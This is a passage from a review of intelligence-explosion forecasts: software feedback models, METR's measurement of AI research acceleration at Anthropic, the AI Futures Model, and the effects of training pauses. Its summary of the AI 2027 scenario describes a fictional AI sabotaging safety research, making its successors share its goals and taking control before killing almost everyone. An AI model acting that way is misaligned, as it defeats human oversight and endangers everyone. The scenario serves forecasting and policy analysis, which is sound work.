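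Another reply is that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can experiment at a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. That raises the ceiling once, but for progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. Even a single large rise might give the leading laboratory a considerable advantage if its rivals couldn't do the same.

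AI researchers could also design better experiments, catch bugs before they waste computation, and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. They might focus on prompts and the tools around a model, which need little computing power to test. Nobody knows how much computing power these methods could save. However, Eth and Davidson worry that past researchers made easy discoveries each time a larger generation of chips let them try something new. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have no new scale to explore.

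### Separating capability from efficiency

These models treat AI labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would together be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

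Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on them with a given amount of computation. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion, and the slower one limits the pace. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and total AI labour doesn't grow.

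Each side has its own return, again measured in doublings per doubling of total research, and each return has to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates that AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The return for efficiency is the ratio of these growth rates (in logarithms, 0.92 divided by 0.86), which is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

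Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses the *time horizon* published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, well above 1.

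The 60% estimate is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If the calculation includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. Tadepalli allows for this uncertainty by drawing the inputs at random 200,000 times. The return on capability exceeds 1 in 85% of the draws, and the return on efficiency exceeds 1 in 56%. Both exceed 1 in the 49% of draws that produce an explosion.

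Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the input ranges span the published evidence. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is probably the bottleneck, because it has the lower return in 80% of the draws. How fast efficiency improves also matters more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of draws where efficiency improves most slowly, but it occurs in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth.

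Estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten. The lowest comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an almost 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the computation. Only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale, which is about 0.09 a year in natural logarithms. If that were the right figure for a fixed stock of chips, the return on efficiency would be about 0.1 and the loop would fade almost at once. Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of r because of the same worry.

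The main estimates of the return on research into software, with Ho and Whitfill's 2025 figure for language models added, are as follows.

| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, historical conditions | – | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson, fixed stock of chips | – | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
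| Tadepalli, efficiency only | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, so the 49% figure does not account for Whitfill and Wu's objection. The model also never reaches full automation. If an AI becomes better than any human at choosing what to research, the model represents this only as a gain in efficiency.

### Feedback outside software

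A software feedback loop that fades when the stock of chips is fixed might not fade if the chips were improving too. The working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that help one another, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, so software research doesn't have to meet the condition alone.

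According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth explodes if every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. This doesn't happen in an ordinary economy because, with a fixed number of workers, each additional machine adds less output than the one before. It becomes possible once machines can also do the workers' tasks.

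In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads growth to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough. To produce such an explosion, the leading laboratory would need access to chip production and the wider economy as well as its own software. Six years would also give rivals much longer to respond than the eight months in Eth and Davidson's accelerating example.

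### How fast the loop can go round

A singularity in these models is a date on which some quantity becomes infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord examined what this would take. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with the usual equation,

rate of improvement = constant × A^r.

The r in this equation is an exponent and differs from Eth and Davidson's r, which is a number of doublings. If A stands for efficiency and parallel work causes no losses, their value of 3 corresponds to an exponent of about 1.7, and their value of 0.7 corresponds to about 0.6. The critical value is 1 on both scales.

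Ord points out that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards this as a lower bound on what might happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. But unlimited cheap labour wouldn't necessarily make AI better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems where a computer can check the answer, and AI may stop improving where no such check exists. A developer could therefore have a thousand times as much AI labour as its rivals and still lack some ability it would need to dominate them.

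The equation also assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. But each new system must be designed, trained and tested before it can work on the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, and a singularity is impossible however large the improvement from each one.

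The most powerful models take months to train, which is an obvious obstacle to rapid self-improvement. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each software gain to shorten training. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, they could cut the next training run to a third of its length and still train the model with ten times as much effective compute. A two-month run would then take under three weeks. They conclude that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Ord thinks training runs can't keep getting shorter indefinitely. A few feedback loops are already very fast, such as an AI rewriting the tools around it, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

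He finds it plausible that progress would begin at the steady exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerate as AI takes over and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth would settle into a new and much faster exponential, then level off as the technology approaches its limits.

It would be hard to tell during the acceleration how far it will go. If an AI's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth could continue in that pattern forever without reaching a singularity, even though it might look like the approach to one. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

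A group could gain a large advantage without a singularity. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one. In his sequence of phases, the gap produced by a fixed lead in time would grow during the acceleration and then hold steady during the fast exponential phase. For example, if software efficiency doubled every month in that phase, a leader six months ahead would have software 64 times as efficient as its rival's until progress levelled off and the rival began to catch up.

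## The AI Futures Model: from automated coding to superintelligence

Most models of the software feedback loop start when AI already does all the research on AI software. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) also estimates when that will happen, and then projects progress up to superintelligence. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by Kokotajlo. As in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, effective compute drives progress, and AI speeds up research as it improves.

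The model divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI takes over the coding at a leading AI company. In the second, it acquires *research taste*, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI does all the research on AI software and keeps improving itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The model tracks five milestones across these stages.

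| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Also match the company's best human researcher in taste, so that AI research no longer needs people |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
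| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The AI must also stay within a limit on computing power. An Automated Coder, for example, must use no more than 5% of the company's total. The last two milestones concern general ability, which the model estimates only very roughly from ability at AI research.

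### Dating the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project thought that, by 2025, test results were better evidence than Davidson's comparisons with the human brain, so it used METR's time horizons. The modeller guesses how long a coding task an Automated Coder would have to complete in 80% of attempts, and extrapolates the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute that would take. The model then projects when a company will have that much.

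Suppose AI can reliably complete tasks that take a person one hour, and an Automated Coder must complete tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours. The length of the tasks AI can complete has to double about 11 times. If each doubling takes four months, the Automated Coder is about 44 months away.

The actual model lets the pace vary. Growth in chips and staff may slow, AI may speed up the research, and the doublings may get easier. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, so the project argues that if such an AI arrives, the trend must reach infinity at some date. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend with a steady one in December 2025 and left his other inputs alone, his date for the Automated Coder slipped by five years, to 2034.

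### When better taste is enough

Once AI has automated coding, speeding it up further helps less and less, because the company's chips can run only so many experiments. Whitfill and Wu studied this limit. Better taste partly overcomes it by getting more out of each experiment. The project therefore uses the model to test whether improving taste could keep progress accelerating with no extra chips and no further gains in coding, which it calls a *taste-only singularity*.

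Let m be the number of doublings in taste per doubling of effective compute, and let each doubling of software efficiency take 2^β times as much research effort as the one before. With a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson's formula applies to taste, with m/β in place of their r. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, that is, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project's median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of its simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. In 17%, doubling times shrink at least as fast as in the group's earlier model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

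If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about 22 months in the median case and about eight months at the earlier model's pace. Either way, the company then gets 32 times as much from each experiment. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the company can still reach superintelligence because its stock of chips keeps growing in the full model, but it may have to wait years for those chips.

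The value of m is hard to defend. The project estimated it from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human performance on various other measures. Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of dates, and thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about particular inputs.

With inputs from Eli Lifland, one of its main developers, the AI Futures Model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three years. His own estimates were 30% and 60%. He raised the figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. These effects take longer than software research, so the three-year figure rose more. If better research taste alone isn't enough to reach superintelligence, many new chips might still let a company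 reach it within three years. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to shift towards research that needs fewer experiments. He judged that these reasons outweighed the errors he hadn't thought of, which would probably make the real takeoff slower.

### METR's simpler model

METR's Thomas Kwa found the AI Futures Model extremely sensitive to one of its 33 parameters, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Changing that parameter alone can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The invented example above shows why. If each of the 11 doublings takes 10% less time than the one before, the Automated Coder arrives after 27 months instead of 44. If each takes 10% longer, it arrives after 74 months. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this parameter precisely.

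METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa published in February 2026, has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. If AI can do a share f of the tasks in AI research, the human researchers, L, all work on the rest. With computing power C,

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ.

Research output improves software, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better software and more chips raise f along an S-shaped curve. Kwa assumed that going from 50% to 73% automation would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

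Kwa made the model cautious by assuming that AI never automates the last few tasks and that extra work on the automated tasks can't make up for slow human work on the others. Even so, the median date for 99% automation is 2032, and by 2035 research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times its level at the start of 2026. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

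Most of the growth in research output comes from chips. At 99% automation, each remaining task has 100 times as many people working on it, but with α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, this raises research output only about 2.5-fold. If that is right, a company with much better AI researchers than its rivals would still need a comparable supply of chips to stay ahead.

The model took about 15 hours to build, and many of its inputs are educated guesses, some borrowed from other forecasters. Its agreement with the AI Futures Model is therefore only weak confirmation. It also doesn't include taste as a separate skill, so it doesn't estimate how quickly superintelligence would follow.

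### The forecasts during 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had kept growing at their fast recent rate with new models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long they take to double from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because he was so impressed by one of the new models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

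By August the developers themselves had doubts about time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. They added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

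Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain over unaided work (the multiplier minus one) therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, this takes about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. The evidence for the current speedup is poor, since it comes partly from surveys in which employees judge their own productivity.

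All three methods gave similar dates, which the developers found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Takeoff is also somewhat slower in the August version, because a company in the model now has to train a new AI before it can benefit from its latest software improvements. This delays every turn of the feedback loop, much as Ord argued must happen.

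The latest update came on 10 November, just after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the team's most aggressive.

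The team responded partly by discarding every simulation that didn't match the new estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When the team also required the runs to match a lower estimate for May, a 1.2-fold acceleration, the dates became later, because the May estimate implied that the acceleration had been building more slowly than in most of those runs. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

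Filtering runs this way is only as reliable as the model that produced them. The few runs that remain come from an extreme part of the model's range. The model had also just failed a test, and the team has only preliminary ideas about why.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, not whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on data that takes a long time to collect, but the model treats the step from AI research to other fields as just another research milestone. Tadepalli also suspects that much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from extra computing power for experiments, which would mean that less of it is due to AI.

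Others doubt the extrapolations themselves. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with OpenAI's data on its own research work. The tasks AI could reliably complete there were about 1/33 as long as an extrapolation of METR's benchmark implied. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

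### What a six-week training delay costs

The model can also estimate how much a slowdown would achieve. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

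The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported the AI Futures Model's median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments with their existing AI. Whatever they discover in those six weeks can go into the delayed training run, which will then produce a better model than it would have in November. The company loses the extra help that the new model would have given in the meantime. If that model would have made research 6% faster, six weeks without it would mean losing about two and a half days of progress. Lifland thinks the AI Futures Model underestimates how long dangerous capabilities would be postponed, but only by a small amount.

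Measures that slow every cycle of the feedback loop have larger effects. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated both waits in the project's takeoff model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay can exceed a single wait because each wait postpones the new model's help in developing the next one. The delay doesn't reach years because researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse.

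A limit on computing power restricts the experiments themselves. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies devote to capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

After the surprise in November, the ranking of these measures is easier to trust than the number of days. If the ranking is right, a leader that pauses one training run may let rivals catch up in released models while losing very little of its research lead.

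### From superintelligence to control of the world

In this model, an AI reaches the superintelligence milestone when it can outthink people, whether or not it obeys anyone or has factories and weapons at its disposal. The project deals with those questions in written scenarios.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, after the year they then considered most likely, although their median dates were later. Lifland describes the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is close to automating its coding in early 2027, when China steals its model and cuts the American lead to a few months. OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Its staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether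 to slow down.

In the "race" ending they carry on. The AI designs its successors to share its goals, and the company and the government use it everywhere because it is so capable. In 2028 robots begin building more robots. Each country fears a rival will overtake it unless it puts AI in charge, so by 2030 AI systems run practically everything, even where people formally approve the decisions. The United States and China agree to build new AI that serves both countries, without realising neither country's AI is loyal to it. The AI then kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending the company slows down for a few months and builds an AI that seems trustworthy. The two countries make a similar deal, but this time the American AI is loyal.

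In the race ending, about two years pass between superintelligence and control of the world. The scenario fills those years with industrial growth, political decisions and fear of rivals, none of which the takeoff model calculates. The American lead is never long enough for the United States to simply impose its will on China, and in the race ending no human wins. Lifland says the team aimed to get the main points right and that many specific details are unlikely. By December 2025 Kokotajlo still expected roughly this sequence of events, though a year or two later than in the scenario, but he no longer expected any one company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain.

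The project's second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that working through a plan as a concrete story exposes difficulties that a more abstract proposal can hide. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, governments coordinate internationally before they regulate AI seriously at home. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have since suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that starting with domestic rules may be better, partly because slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal.

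## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

Every forecast of a fast takeoff assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research. Several groups have tried to measure how much it already does, and their results range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speedup. They differ so much partly because a speedup on a task is much larger than the resulting speedup in AI progress.

Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The same work now takes 55% of a week, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. If chips for experiments matter as much as labour, software research speeds up only by the square root of that, or about 1.35 times. If software provides half of the growth in effective compute and bigger training runs provide the rest, overall progress is only about 17% faster. (The figures are invented.)

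AI could speed up research once, to a new, steady pace, without progress continuing to accelerate. A fixed lead in time would then give the leader a larger advantage than before, but that advantage would stop growing. The fastest takeoff models produce enormous gaps between the leader and its rivals only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

### Speed on individual tasks

METR ran trials in which software developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. In early 2025, the developers were 19% slower with AI. Later trials gave signs of a speedup, but METR (2026) found its size hard to measure because 30% to 50% of the developers kept some tasks out of the trials that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trials likely underestimate its effect.

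Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own judgement. In May 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed and the value of work. People use AI for extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing, so the gain in speed can look larger than the gain in value. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

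The volume of code is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Earlier in the year, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic had become about 1.6 times as fast. These figures are directly relevant to coding uplift, which the AI Futures Project extrapolates to forecast when its Automated Coder will arrive, but they don't measure how much the extra code improves AI.

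OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, up from modest amounts at the start of the year.

More spending doesn't necessarily mean more research, so OpenAI also estimates how often the agents succeed. For the September report, an AI classifier judged the outcome of each task and estimated how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. In November, OpenAI published new figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without help completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success depended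 heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code for inference, which means running trained models.

The 46% is a share of only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. A rising success rate understates the agents' progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstates it if researchers have learned which tasks suit agents. The September report also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. Researchers were running a record number of experiments each, but OpenAI also had more chips, so agents may not be the cause. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

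Kwa's and Tadepalli's models both use the share of AI research that AI can do as an input. To calculate that share from OpenAI's success rates, a modeller would need a full list of research tasks and the weight of each. Epoch AI has made a first attempt at such a list, which covers more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, and a model would still have to account for tasks that delay the others.

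### Research without a clear target

Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what a good answer would look like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the questions behind two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and access to chips for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

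The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, even repairing machines that crashed. Most collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the resulting papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. AI reviewers repeatedly told them their drafts were not good enough. The agents needed a different approach, but they responded by adding caveats. Each finished with more than half of its AI budget unspent.

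These are failures of research taste, the skill that AI acquires in the second stage of the AI Futures Model. One of that model's inputs is how fast taste improves as effective compute grows, which can't be estimated from two papers graded at one time. The graders also knew AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, so the choice of model and software tools doesn't seem to explain them, though stronger models have come out since.

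AI can save researchers a great deal of time even if it can't come up with good ideas itself. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. It is also unclear how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that much of it may come from improving well-defined scores, a kind of work in which agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks.

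### Overall progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

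The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

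The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure the AI Futures Project used to update its forecasts. The result surprised many people. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected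 a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Outsiders can't check the central conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, Anthropic has useful knowledge that its rivals lack, and some of its speedup could widen its lead, though the redactions prevent outsiders from estimating by how much.

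The tests also measure only part of what AI research requires. Bot Mutiny reports that, in METR's view, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. High scores on coding tests can be misleading. METR's *Notes* describe an earlier study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard automated test. Anthropic's models are also approaching the highest possible scores on many of the company's tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

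### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Software is only one source of progress, so Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that it would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in its assessment, uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate. If labour and chips for experiments matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

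Since ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's final guess is a speedup of about 10 times. Anthropic staff have informally reported about 12 times. A tenfold speedup in this sense is worth much more than ten times as many staff, because it is as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

The calculation depends on how easily labour can replace chips. Cotra assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could more than double research output, which is too little to make software improve 2.5 times as fast. So if METR is right about both the pace and its cause, a shortage of chips can't be limiting research that severely. But METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute. If Anthropic also greatly increased its compute for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, researchers would have needed less help from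 AI.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when automation is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but still less than twofold. The central estimate in the unpublished version, however, was just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

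Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic already has. Expected progress counts toward the threshold as well as observed progress, so the company could meet it before any measurement showed a doubling.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

Cotra thinks researchers will by default keep getting faster as AI improves. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

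METR's headline figure compares the average pace in two periods, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of the second. A single large jump could also raise the average. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be explained by one jump, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace, but he argues that the unreleased models METR included rule this out.

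An industry's growth can also appear to accelerate when no single company's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster simply because Anthropic's share was rising. This source of acceleration ends once Anthropic makes up most of the total.

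Keeping AI research at twice its old pace requires more help from AI every year. Suppose research effort normally has to double every year to keep progress steady. To sustain twice that pace, effort has to quadruple every year. If new staff and chips still provide only one doubling a year, AI has to provide the other. A company could therefore correctly measure that its pace has doubled and still fall back towards its old pace later if its AI no longer improved fast enough.

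The software feedback models require an estimate of how much each further doubling of research would improve software if the stock of chips stayed fixed. None of these studies measured that, because the companies were adding chips throughout. Ho and Whitfill argue that the whole debate about an intelligence explosion relies on shaky data, and that experiments are the best way to get better data. For example, a company could give similar research teams the same problem but different numbers of chips, and measure how far the teams with fewer chips fall behind.

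## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country with faster AI research would still need an industrial base to turn that research into wealth or weapons. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson considered whether the leading country's economy could peacefully outgrow the rest of the world's until it produced more than 99% of global output. He set aside the possibility that others would use force to stop it, and he called his conclusions tentative.

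### Why a larger economy could pull away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant, so an economy eight times the size of Britain's would stay eight times as large.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. An economy could then use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, a pattern called *superexponential growth*. He illustrates it with the equation

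Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t),

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years that have passed, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. This is the solution of dY/dt = k × Y², so the growth rate at any moment is k times current output. An economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

For example, suppose two blocs that neither trade nor copy each other start with outputs of 60 and 40 and annual growth rates of 3% and 2%. Then k, the growth rate divided by output, is 0.0005 for both.

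| Year | Larger bloc's output | Its growth rate | Smaller bloc's output | Its growth rate | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 98% |

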